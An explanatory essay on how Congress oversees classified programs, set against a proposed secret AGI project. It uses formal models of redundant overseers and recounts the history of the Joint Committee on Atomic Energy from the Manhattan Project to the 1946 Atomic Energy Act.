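# One committee or several: how Congress should oversee secret national programs, from atomic energy to a classified AGI project

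## How Congress divides power over secret programs

Members of the United States Congress oversee the programs they have created and funded by questioning officials, reading reports, changing the law, and approving or refusing money. Committees do most of this work, and for most programs they do much of it in public. A few committees oversee secret programs behind closed doors, and Congress has organized those committees in two ways. From 1946 to 1977, it gave nearly all the power over the nuclear program to a single panel, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). It now divides power over intelligence and defense among several committees in each chamber.

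Artificial intelligence has reopened the choice between these arrangements. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program," modeled on the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners define AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, also wants the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wants the project to have a "DX" rating, which would put its orders ahead of others at suppliers. All twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole. The recommendation doesn't specify which committee would oversee the program or how much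 of it would be secret. If Congress took the advice and the program was classified, Congress would have to decide whether one committee or several should write its governing law, set its budget, learn what it was doing and be able to stop it. Since the report, senators have begun proposing new committees on AI.

### Committees and their territory

Congress splits its work among more than 200 committees and subcommittees. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, distinguishes three main types in *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). Standing committees, such as Armed Services and Judiciary, are permanent. The House has 20 and the Senate has 16, and they consider bills and oversee the agencies in their field. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject and gives it only the powers in its founding resolution. Some select committees last for decades.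 The House and Senate intelligence committees are select committees, though the House one works much like a standing committee. A joint committee has members from both chambers. Unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), which could send bills to the floor of both chambers, today's four permanent joint committees do not handle bills. They carry out studies or housekeeping, such as supervising government printing.

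A committee's jurisdiction is its right to receive bills and oversee agencies on a subject. It usually comes from chamber rules. Rule X of the U.S. House of Representatives assigns subjects to standing committees, and the Speaker refers bills to them on that basis. According to the House manual, the full House can override the rule by sending a bill to any committee, which gives that committee jurisdiction. Congress can also fix jurisdiction by statute, as it did for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A chamber can rewrite its rules by its own vote, whereas changing a statute takes both chambers and normally the president. A statute still protects a committee's jurisdiction only partly, because the Constitution lets each chamber decide its own procedure.

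Committee jurisdictions overlap, and Congress can manage the overlap without redrawing them. One way is sequential referral, in which a second committee receives a bill after the first has reported it. In 2004, the Senate Armed Services Committee routinely claimed intelligence bills this way, while other committees with the same right had not used it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consolidating Intelligence Appropriation and Authorization in a Single Committee*. Another way is shared membership. Under the resolution printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, the Senate intelligence committee has up to fifteen appointed members, eight of whom must come from Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, two from each.

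Congress also divides power between authorizing and appropriating committees. Authorizing committees write the laws that create, continue or change programs, and recommend how much those programs may receive. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bills that provide the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, authorizers analyze whether a program is worthwhile, while appropriators analyze how much each item should get and whether the agency spent its money as Congress intended.

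### One secret program through a year

In a hypothetical case, the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, wants $300 million for a new satellite in fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025.

The request takes shape long before that date. The Director of National Intelligence manages the budget for intelligence that serves the whole government, the National Intelligence Program, and a Pentagon under secretary manages a separate one for military intelligence. The two issue joint guidance, and the office's managers fit the satellite into it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgets explains that the director's finance staff then justify each program in classified books for the House and Senate intelligence committees. The public learns little beyond the total request for the national program, which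 the president must disclose by law. The Senate intelligence committee's *Senate Report 119-51* notes that the director disclosed it on June 4, 2025. The total was $81.9 billion, which includes the satellite but doesn't show its cost separately.

Each intelligence committee next writes an authorization bill and lists the amounts for individual programs in a classified annex. The two committees then negotiate a common version. They described the 2026 agreement in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The agreed annex contains a schedule of amounts, and section 6102 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives that schedule the status of law. The satellite's $300 million is therefore legally binding, although it doesn't appear in the published act. Congress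 completed the act in December 2025, more than two months into the fiscal year it covers.

The Senate intelligence committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says that both Appropriations Committees and the president may read the annex, as well as the two committees that write it. Any senator may also review it under Senate and committee rules. Access can be much narrower for covert actions, which are activities abroad in which the government means to hide its role. The president may limit news of the most sensitive ones to the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the top member of each party on each intelligence committee. An official who testifies that "Congress was informed" may therefore mean that only eight members were told.

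The satellite still needs an appropriation. Most intelligence funding is in the annual defense appropriations bill, which the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees write. They can choose a different amount from the authorizers, but the law links the two decisions unusually closely for intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, money that an agency formally requested counts as "specifically authorized" only to the extent that Congress both authorized and appropriated it. If the intelligence committees approve $300 million and the appropriators provide $200 million, the office has $200 million. The statute's text appears to give the same result if the figures are reversed. Either pair of committees can therefore keep the program's funding below what the other wants, and an increase requires both.

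The office must report during the year. Intelligence agencies have a standing duty to keep the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and its House counterpart "fully and currently informed", and the committees add specific orders with deadlines. The explanatory statement for 2026, for example, orders an inventory of secure phones within 90 days and a study of drones at the border within 180. A reporting duty is only as strong as what a committee can do when officials ignore it. A year before the statement, Congress had required by law a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The committees record in the statement that the agencies had neither set up the group nor responded to repeated inquiries, and they ordered it again, this time within 30 days.

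Finally, suppose that in March 2026 engineers find a fault in the satellite, and the office wants to take $40 million from another program to fix it. Under the same U.S. Code title, the new use must have a higher priority and must meet an emergent need or make the program more effective or efficient. Congress must not have refused money for it. The responsible official must also notify the intelligence and Appropriations committees of each chamber. The law doesn't require the committees' approval, but a statement in the U.S. Senate's record on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993) describes an understanding that officials would obtain their concurrence before certain shifts went ahead, as a matter of comity between the branches.

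If the $40 million had been ordinary defense research money, different people would have decided. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on such shifts puts the threshold for research accounts at $15 million or 20 percent, whichever is less. Above that, the department needs prior approval from the chair and senior minority member of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees in each chamber. Civilian agencies often have to notify only the Appropriations Committees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* describes. By choosing which department houses an AGI project and which budget pays for it, a president would therefore also largely determine who in Congress hears that its plans have changed.

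### Four meanings of consolidation

Calls to "consolidate" oversight can refer to any of four changes, and Congress can make one without the others.

Congress can replace a House committee and a Senate committee with one joint committee. It can give a single panel in a chamber the jurisdiction over secret programs that Armed Services, Judiciary, Foreign Relations and other committees now hold. It can combine authorizing and appropriating in one committee, which writes both a program's law and its budget. Or it can limit information to one panel. This last change requires no transfer of jurisdiction, since other committees may keep every formal right over a program and still be unable to use those rights because they don't know what the program does.

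The combined committee in the table below is the version the 9/11 Commission proposed in 2004 after its official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001.

| Arrangement | Chambers joined | Subject committees joined | Authorizing and appropriating joined | Information limited to one panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCAE, 1946–1977 | Yes | Yes | No | Largely |
| Today's intelligence committees | No | Partly | No | No |
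| Combined committee, as proposed in 2004 | No | Partly | Yes | Not by itself |

The JCAE had 18 members, half from each chamber. The Congressional Research Service attributes its strength to exclusive jurisdiction over its subject and to data that other committees could not get, and names the Appropriations Committees as its only rivals in Congress. The JCAE never controlled appropriations, so its record provides almost no evidence about the third change. It provides good evidence about the first, second and fourth changes taken together, but poor evidence about any one of them. The 9/11 Commission nonetheless offered a joint committee on the JCAE model and a pair of combined committees as alternative ways to reach the same goal. Combined committees have a precedent from 1878 to 1922, when authorizing committees wrote many of the annual spending bills, but those bills were public, and members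 outside the committee could read what they were voting on.

"Partly" in the table also covers different arrangements. Both intelligence committees lead on intelligence but share jurisdiction over it. The House committee has authorizing power over military intelligence, while the Senate committee can only make informal recommendations to Armed Services. The 2004 proposal would have moved control of the money but might not have settled such boundaries between committees.

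### What oversight is for

Members of Congress disagree about why they should oversee secret programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), some want to help the agencies perform better, some want to counterbalance the president, and others want to check the agencies themselves, whose officials may resist the president or break the law. Members who want to help the agencies will tend to value a small expert committee that officials trust, while those who want to check the agencies will see that trust as a warning sign.

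Of the aims of oversight, finding error and abuse has the strongest historical support. Before the 1970s, subcommittees of the Armed Services Committees nominally oversaw the CIA, and Congress largely trusted the agency to regulate itself. Senator Frank Church, who led the Senate's investigation of the results, blamed the agencies' "immunity from congressional oversight" for many of their failures and misdeeds. Secrecy makes the task harder. Lee Hamilton, the vice chair of the 9/11 Commission, pointed out that reporters and interest groups lack the information to help, which leaves Congress as the only independent overseer. He concluded that the intelligence committees needed more power, including power over money. Opponents draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They argue, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its 2004 report, that somebody inside Congress must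 catch a committee's mistakes if nobody outside can, and that an agency will find it harder to win over four committees than two. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is right depends on the factual question of whether overseers fail more often because they are weak or because they are close to the people they oversee.

The second aim is to control money. Hamilton argued that officials listen to whoever sets their budget. But reviewing a budget line by line takes a lot of time, and a committee that had to do it might neglect to ask whether the program works. Multiyear contracts like those the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would complicate budget control under any committee design, since they can commit money beyond the next annual vote.

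Critics of a joint intelligence committee have argued that creating one could increase the number of people who handle secrets, which seems to make secrets harder to keep. If the new panel turned out weak, they say, other committees would reassert their old claims to oversight.

Speed matters too, but the number of committees may affect it less than it appears to. In 2024, a federal commission on defense budgeting wanted the Pentagon to respond faster to new threats. It left the four committees in place and proposed raising the threshold for shifting research money without their approval from $15 million to $25 million. Congress can speed up decisions by requiring approval for fewer shifts, however many committees do the approving, but it gives up some control.

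The last aim is accountability to the rest of Congress and the public. The few members who see a secret program act for hundreds of colleagues, most of whom don't see it, and for a public that isn't allowed to. The 9/11 Commission wanted a "relatively small group" of members with time to master the subject, so that voters and colleagues would know whom to hold responsible. Its plan would have cut each intelligence committee to seven or nine members and let them serve indefinitely. Opponents replied that, over the years, fewer and fewer members outside the committee would know enough to question its recommendations. Colleagues would know whom to blame for a failure, but they might never learn that it had happened.

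## What theory predicts about one overseer and several

Opponents of a single powerful committee want somebody else in Congress to be able to catch its mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau argued for such duplication in general in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He pointed out that engineers build in overlap on purpose, as in the backup safety systems of airliners, while specialists in public administration regarded overlapping agencies as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Landau was writing about agencies, but his reasoning also applies to committees.

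### Redundancy and shared blind spots

Suppose each overseer has probability q of missing a certain fault, independently of the others. Then the probability that all n overseers miss it is q^n. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* quotes an example from a later article by Landau. If a system fails one time in 100, two such systems fail together one time in 10,000, and four fail together one time in 100 million.

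Committees are unlikely to be that reliable, and they aren't independent. If officials from one agency brief them all, every committee will miss any fault those officials leave out or don't know about. Let c be the probability that a fault lies in such a shared blind spot. The chance that every committee misses a fault is then c + (1 - c)q^n. The figures in the table are invented. Each overseer misses 30 percent of the faults it could have seen, and in the last column 10 percent of faults are in the blind spot.

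| Overseers | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

Even with the blind spot, adding a second overseer greatly reduces the chance of a miss. This fits the argument of Landau's student Jonathan Bendor in *Parallel Systems* (1985) that backups can improve reliability without being completely independent. But going from four overseers to eight lowers the chance of a miss by less than one percentage point, and no number of overseers can bring it below 10 percent. If Congress kept four overseers and halved the blind spot instead, the chance would fall to 5.8 percent. A technical staff that can inspect a program for itself may therefore help more than several extra committees listening to the same briefing.

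Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to a sound decision 5 percent of the time, and any one of them can stop it, eight independent overseers will stop about 34 percent of sound decisions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a missed fault would be compared with a needless delay. It might well be acceptable for a program whose failure could be catastrophic, but it probably isn't for routine purchases.

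### When overseers rely on one another

Landau's formula treats q as fixed, which is roughly true for a valve. But a committee decides how hard to look, and it may look less hard if it expects others to do the work, which economists call free-riding.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modeled redundant agencies that choose their own effort. As Doran summarizes it, duplication raises reliability only if each agency has a moderate chance of success and effort is not much of a burden. Duplication helps more when the agencies' goals are far from those of Congress, because Congress can then benefit from the competition. Agencies that already share Congress's goals may leave the work to each other, so that adding one makes failure more likely.

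A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the same problem could affect overseers. Each of n overseers chooses a probability e of detecting a fault, at a cost of e^2, so that each extra bit of diligence costs more than the last. Each gains b if anyone finds the fault. An overseer's extra effort matters only when all the others miss, which happens with probability (1 - e)^(n-1) if everyone chooses the same e. Each overseer keeps adding effort until the expected gain from a little more equals its cost:

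b(1 - e)^(n-1) = 2e

The solution depends heavily on how b changes with the number of overseers, n. In the first pair of columns below, each overseer gains the full value of 1, however many there are. In the second pair, they split it equally, so b = 1/n.

| Overseers | Effort of each, full gain | Joint detection, full gain | Effort of each, split gain | Joint detection, split gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
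| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Overseers free-ride in both cases, each doing less as their number grows. When each gets the full gain, the added overseers more than make up for the lost effort. Eight would find still more, about 95 percent of faults, if they could commit to whatever equal effort served them best as a group. When they split the gain, eight overseers together find fewer faults than one would alone. Two overseers find as many faults as one when each keeps about 83 percent of a sole overseer's gain, and eight do when each keeps about 30 percent.

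What a committee stands to gain depends on what its members fear. Members who fear the disaster will fear it just as much if seven other committees are also watching, so for them b stays near 1. Members who mainly fear blame have less to fear when other committees are watching, because voters and colleagues will spread the blame around. Most members presumably have both motives. The 9/11 Commission's wish for a small group with clear responsibility therefore has some theoretical support, even though that design gives up redundancy.

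In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) developed a fuller model of this problem for Congress. Two committees oversee one agency and want the same thing from it. Each can spend resources on an audit that may reveal how difficult the agency's project is, and each sees the other's findings. Gailmard separates the public benefits of an audit, which both committees enjoy, from private benefits such as publicity, which go only to the committee that conducted it.

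Suppose an audit is certain to succeed and is worth 10 to each committee in better policy, plus 2 in publicity to whichever performs it. If the audit costs 15, neither committee will order it, because the one that did would get back only 12. A single committee acting for both would order it, because the total benefit is 22. If the audit costs less than 12, one of the two committees will order it anyway, and if it costs more than 22, nobody should. Free-riding therefore prevents worthwhile audits only when they cost between 12 and 22, and for many audits having two committees does no harm.

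Secrecy shrinks a committee's private benefit from an audit toward zero, because the committee can't publicize classified work. Some audits that were just worth doing no longer are. Gailmard assumes that findings pass freely between committees. If secrecy rules keep one committee from seeing another's findings, it can't free-ride on them, but it can't use them either, and the two may duplicate each other's work.

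Better auditing can make the problem worse. Suppose an audit costs 2 and brings no publicity, and a success by either committee is worth 10 to each. If each audit succeeds 72 percent of the time, a second one is just worth its cost to the committee that orders it, and at least one of the two succeeds about 92 percent of the time. At 73 percent, the second audit is no longer worth its cost to either committee on its own, so one drops out and the chance of learning the truth falls from 92 to 73 percent. Gailmard also finds that turning committees into oversight specialists widens the range of costs at which they do too little oversight, because more of what they produce benefits everyone.

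The number of overseers matters even after the audits are finished. An agency with an easy project is tempted to call it hard and collect praise for keeping the cost down. A committee that can't tell the difference rewards thrift less generously and accepts some waste as a result. When there are two such committees, each makes that adjustment without allowing for the other's, and the agency has too little reason to economize. Using simple numbers in Gailmard's equations, the agency's effort is 1.0 under fully informed overseers, 0.7 under one uninformed committee and 0.4 under two. If the committees know how hard the project is, two can get as much effort from the agency as one. In this model, having several overseers reduces effort mainly when they are uninformed, as overseers of secret programs often are.

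Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, applies this reasoning to American intelligence, arguing that overseers shirk when there are too many of them and that agencies "forum shop" for the overseer most likely to give them what they want. Gibson points out that scandals from the Nixon years to the CIA's detention program all happened under several overseers, and that the usual response was to add more. This is a fair criticism of adding overseers, but it is weak evidence that having several caused the scandals, because the examples include no agencies with a single overseer for comparison. Gibson also counts presidents, courts and inspectors general as overseers, along with committees.

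A related danger arises when reviewers act one after another. *Too Many Steps of Review?*, an essay in Law & Liberty, describes a model in which each reviewer pays attention only some of the time, partly because the others might be paying attention, so occasionally a measure passes that nobody has studied closely. The same could happen under sequential referral if the second committee assumes that the first one read the bill.

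### Experts and enthusiasts

A secret program is usually hard to understand as well as hard to see. In the late 1980s, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel developed a theory of why a legislator would bother to learn such a subject. As Doran explains the theory, legislators often don't know what effects a policy will have. Finding out takes a member a lot of time, while the benefits of a better policy go to everyone. The chamber therefore has to offer deference in return for the work. For example, the House might bring a committee's bill to the floor under a closed rule, which bars amendments. Committee members can then reveal what they know without worrying that colleagues will use it to rewrite the bill against them.

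As an example with invented numbers, suppose that mastering a program takes a member 3 units of effort and that the resulting policy is worth 1 to that member, so nobody studies. If deference gives the member influence worth another 4, the total is 5 and studying is worthwhile. Now divide that influence equally among four committees. Each member who studies gets 1 from the better policy and 1 from influence, which is less than the effort required, so the chamber again has no experts.

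The effect should be stronger for classified subjects, because members can't display their expertise to voters and have fewer other uses for it. The JCAE is the obvious example of a committee that colleagues had reason to defer to.

Doran notes a gap in the theory. If the whole chamber benefits equally from good information, it isn't clear why committee members would do most of the work, unless deference also lets them tilt policy in their own favor. In that case, the chamber gets expertise by giving members influence over the result, and how far the result departs from what the chamber wants depends on who is on the committee.

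Barry Weingast and William Marshall gave a less flattering account of committees in 1988. In their theory, members want different things for their constituents and could all gain by trading votes, but such trades are hard to enforce. A member who votes for a colleague's dam this year may not get the promised vote for a shipyard next year. Committees solve this problem by giving members lasting control over the subjects they care about most. Members from farm districts join Agriculture, those with defense contractors at home join Armed Services, and each group lets the others control their own subjects.

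The worry for oversight is that a committee may attract members who want its program to grow. They will learn the subject thoroughly, and colleagues will defer to them, but they will have little desire to find a fault that could end the program's funding. Both theories can be true of the same committee, but they differ on what its typical member is like, and Krehbiel's own research found only limited support for the idea that members sort themselves by constituency interest. His theory also predicts that the chamber will defer more readily to a committee with varied members whose views aren't far from the chamber's own. The reserved seats on the Senate intelligence committee add variety, although some go to members of Armed Services and Appropriations, who may have their own reasons to like large programs.

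Doran argues that dividing jurisdiction can strengthen the enthusiasts. A university that wants a subsidy can ask the education, science, agriculture, and tax committees in turn. It needs only one to agree, and it may persuade several. But Anne Joseph O'Connell, a legal scholar, has argued that overlap can make it harder for interest groups to capture congressional committees.

The disagreement largely disappears once it is clear whether a program needs approval from every committee or from only one. Adding committees makes approval less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. Suppose that each of four committees would independently approve a program with probability 0.4. The program's chance of success is less than 3 percent if all four must approve, and about 87 percent if any one of them can. The spy satellite in the earlier example needed every approval, since its full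 $300 million had to be both authorized and appropriated. An agency that could pay for the same work from either a defense account or an intelligence account would be closer to needing only one.

### Who raises the alarm

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can oversee an agency. In police-patrol oversight, members and their staff look for problems themselves: they read documents, commission studies, visit sites and hold hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress arranges for citizens and interest groups to watch the agency and complain when something goes wrong. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, fire-alarm oversight requires that people have access to information, the right to challenge the agency in court, and some help in acting together.

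Fire alarms are attractive because other people do most of the watching. A committee that rarely holds hearings may still be well informed if angry companies and residents of polluted towns call its members. The method also helps with the shared blind spot, since the people who complain don't depend on the agency's briefings.

Secrecy removes most of these people, as Hamilton's remark about reporters and interest groups implies. A town can't complain about a hazard it doesn't know about, and a company can't protest a contract it never heard of. Only a small number of insiders remain, such as employees, contractors and inspectors general. Some owe their jobs to the program, and all risk punishment if they take a secret to the wrong person.

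Congress can make it easier or harder to sound an alarm. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modeled how much Congress learns from patrols and alarms, and found that it depends partly on how hard it is to sound an alarm. An employee with one authorized committee to approach at least knows where to go, but has nowhere else to go if that committee's leaders favor the program. Two authorized committees would be safer in this respect, even if neither patrolled more than a single committee would.

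With few alarms, overseers of secret programs have to rely on patrols, which are laborious enough that each committee is tempted to leave them to another. Secrecy therefore strengthens the case for a second committee, by increasing the need for an independent check, and the case against one, by making each committee less willing to do the checking. Amy Zegart, in the Hoover Institution's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, also blames much of the trouble on Congress itself, particularly its limited expertise and its weak power over intelligence budgets. She argues that electoral incentives and committees' defense of their turf have kept both problems in place. If she is right, a new committee whose members have the same incentives could have much the same weaknesses as the old ones.

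### Counting possible leakers

The usual argument for telling fewer people is that each additional person might leak the secret. If each of m people leaks with probability r in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 - (1 - r)^m. If r is one in 1,000, that chance is 0.8 percent for the Gang of Eight and 9.5 percent for 100 members and staff.

These figures leave out everyone else who knows the secret, so they can overstate how much safer a small committee is. Suppose a project has 5,000 cleared employees and contractors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year. The chance of a leak that year is 39.3 percent before anyone in Congress is told. Adding 40 people in Congress who are just as discreet raises it to 39.6 percent. If those 40 are each ten times as likely to leak as the employees, the total is 41.7 percent. Telling Congress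 noticeably increases the risk only when very few people in the executive branch know the secret, as may be the case for a sensitive covert action, or when members know something that most of the workforce doesn't.

The model's main weakness is that it treats r as a fixed trait of each person, when r probably depends on the arrangement. People may be more careful in a small group, where investigators could trace a leak more easily. But a member or an employee who thinks a program is illegal may keep quiet if there is an official place to object and go to a reporter if there isn't, so cutting m could raise r. The formula also counts every leak as equally harmful, although revealing a weapon design is very different from revealing evidence of a crime.

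### Agencies and their overseers together

O'Connell brought many of these arguments together in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), an article about the reforms that followed September 11. Besides the two intelligence committees, O'Connell counted fifteen congressional committees that oversaw at least one agency involved in intelligence. The article finds benefits and drawbacks in redundancy, both among the agencies and among their overseers.

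Doran reports several benefits of overlap. Overlapping agencies may be less prone to groupthink and capture, and they compete with each other. Overlapping committees may bring different kinds of expertise, and they increase the number of members who know something about intelligence, which answers the complaint that a small permanent committee would leave few outsiders able to question it. But duplicated agencies can also be expensive, make worse decisions and fail to cooperate. O'Connell also warns that members may preserve duplication because it gives them projects to claim credit for. Congress's failure to consolidate is therefore poor evidence that it has judged several overseers to be better.

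Treating agencies and committees together is useful because redundancy in one can partly replace redundancy in the other. The economist William Niskanen pointed out in 1971 that an agency usually knows what its work costs while the legislature doesn't, and can use that knowledge to get too large a budget. His remedy was to have agencies compete. If two agencies analyze the same foreign missile, even a single committee can compare their answers and ask why they differ, which it can't do when there is only one agency of that kind. Someone who wanted both one secret national project and one committee to oversee it would be removing both checks, and would need to find an independent source of information elsewhere.

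### When theory favors each arrangement

In theory, one overseer works better when the subject takes years to learn, when members care more about credit and blame than about the outcome, or when additional committees would hear the same briefing from the same officials. Even then, the chamber must be able to put skeptics on the committee and keep them there, because a committee of enthusiasts would have expertise but little desire to use it against the program. Several overseers work better when each has its own staff, sources and expertise, when missing a fault would be much worse than a false alarm, and when the agency can't go ahead with the approval of just one sympathetic committee.

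These conditions don't apply equally to the four kinds of consolidation. Merging a House and a Senate committee removes a second look at the same subject, which is valuable if the two investigate separately. Merging subject committees loses less if they have all been learning the same things, and more if one understands weapons and another understands privacy law. Combining authorization with appropriation gives a committee more control over the agency, but it reduces the number of required consents from two to one. Restricting information to a single panel protects secrecy least when thousands of employees already know it.

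A chamber can also separate the power to investigate from the power to decide. Doran recommends something similar for ordinary legislation, letting several committees design competing programs but reducing their power to push all of them into law. For a secret program, one committee would have clear responsibility for the law or the budget, while a second, with its own staff and direct access to the program, would have the right to investigate and report to the chamber. The second committee couldn't block routine decisions, so it would cause fewer needless delays. But its members might lose interest, since influence is what makes hard study worthwhile, and the chamber would have to give their findings enough weight to keep good members engaged.

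## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

Congress created the JCAE just after World War II, during which nearly all members had unknowingly voted to fund the atomic bomb.

### Paying for the bomb

In *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, recommended that President Roosevelt ask Congress for at least $315 million to continue work on an atomic weapon. The War Department funded this work, the Manhattan Project, from two accounts, one for the Corps of Engineers and one for "Expediting Production," according to Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945).

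General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave people, including members of Congress, only the information their jobs required. This rule became harder to maintain in early 1944, when officials expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt then had Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall brief the leaders of both parties. On February 18, the three men told Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders what the project had cost and how destructive the weapon was likely to be. In June, Stimson and Bush told the two Senate leaders and the senior member of each party on the Senate's military appropriations subcommittee. All seven legislators promised to help, and the House leaders agreed to move the money through committee without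 revealing its purpose.

Accounts differ on how many members knew. The seven names come from the National Counterintelligence Center, while Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says eight. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, whose *The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1961) is the main study of the JCAE, described an informal joint committee of four, made up of the chairs of the Appropriations and Military Affairs Committees in each chamber. That doesn't fit the known briefings, since none of the seven chaired any of those committees. In February 1945, Patterson also suggested that Stimson approach the leaders he had already briefed "and also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees," which implies that those chairs were not yet in the group. The chairs may have learned something informally, but the four-man committee looks like a later simplification.

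Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as knowing. House appropriators who handled the military budget had heard about the project "in a general way" in secret sessions. In February 1945, officials told another House subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and was important to winning the war, but refused to answer several further questions. Later that month, Patterson met three appropriators who wanted to know more. He told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and tried to reassure them by citing the reputations of Bush and the industrial contractors.

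One of the three, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled that Engel threatened to make a speech in Congress about waste unless he could see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Stimson and a senior colleague persuaded Engel to drop his objections in return for a visit. In May 1945, Groves showed Engel and four other House appropriators around the Tennessee works for two days, and they came back ready to support the budget. The War Department had earlier turned away a Senate committee under Harry Truman that wanted to visit the project's site in Washington State as part of its investigation of war spending.

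Of the four kinds of consolidation, the wartime arrangement involved only the restriction of information, and that was incomplete. About 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, so members heard rumors from constituents and asked about the land, roads and housing that outsiders could see. Patterson proposed giving Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being." The leaders who knew about the bomb could have asked harder questions, but they had little means of checking the answers. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* explains that until 1946 Congress relied for information on the departments it was supposed to watch.

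### Soldiers or civilians

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy and which committees would oversee them. On September 6, 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee to study the subject. The Senate agreed without debate. The House did not act, because President Truman's allies there preferred to leave the subject to existing committees, which Democrats controlled.

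In October the administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have created a powerful commission with close ties to the military. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, where the department had allies. In the Senate, several members objected that sending the bill to that committee's Senate counterpart would imply that atomic energy was only a weapon.

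Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, ended the deadlock by persuading the Senate to set up a special committee, which he chaired. Vandenberg argued for a small committee. He warned that a large one would mean "a scattering of responsibility," and thought the military would trust a small one more with secrets. Senators rejected a proposal for 18 members and settled on 11.

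Meanwhile, Truman privately withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill, which severely limited the president's power to remove commissioners. McMahon's committee wrote a different bill, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission whose five members the president could dismiss. Truman signed it on August 1 as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The same act created the JCAE, but members of Congress said little about the committee. They argued mostly about patents, private industry and how to protect secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce, who would sit on the JCAE that year, described members as "torn between a distaste for the vast dictatorial domestic powers" of the new commission and fear for national security. That unease may explain why they accepted a strong overseer. But a Senate report had presented the joint committee mainly as a way to keep Congress informed, and the committee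 acquired much of its power later. Green and Rosenthal found no sign that Congress had thought about who would chair it or how it would send bills to the two chambers.

### What the committee could do

Each chamber supplied nine of the JCAE's 18 members, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party, so a party could hold at most ten seats, however large its majorities. Leaders usually appointed senior members, including some from Armed Services and Foreign Relations. Membership had no term limit and did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so members could stay for years and learn the subject without giving up another post.

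By law, "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" that related primarily to the commission or to atomic energy went to the JCAE. The commission also had to keep it "fully and currently informed." The intelligence committees later received the same right in the same words, so the wording alone can't explain the JCAE's influence. A better explanation, from Green and Rosenthal, is that members insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending, which let members help make them.

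The committee had enough staff to use what it learned. It employed about 20 people, when most standing committees were allowed four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow experts and facilities from the agencies it oversaw. This gave it technical knowledge few committees could match, although some of that knowledge came from people whose own program the committee was reviewing.

Its members voted as one body, and ten votes carried a measure, so in principle nine representatives and one senator could have outvoted the other eight senators. The committee then sent identical bills to the House and the Senate. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they normally appoint a conference committee to reconcile them. For the JCAE's annual authorization bills, the conference members came from the JCAE itself, so the people who had written a bill also decided what happened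 to their colleagues' changes.

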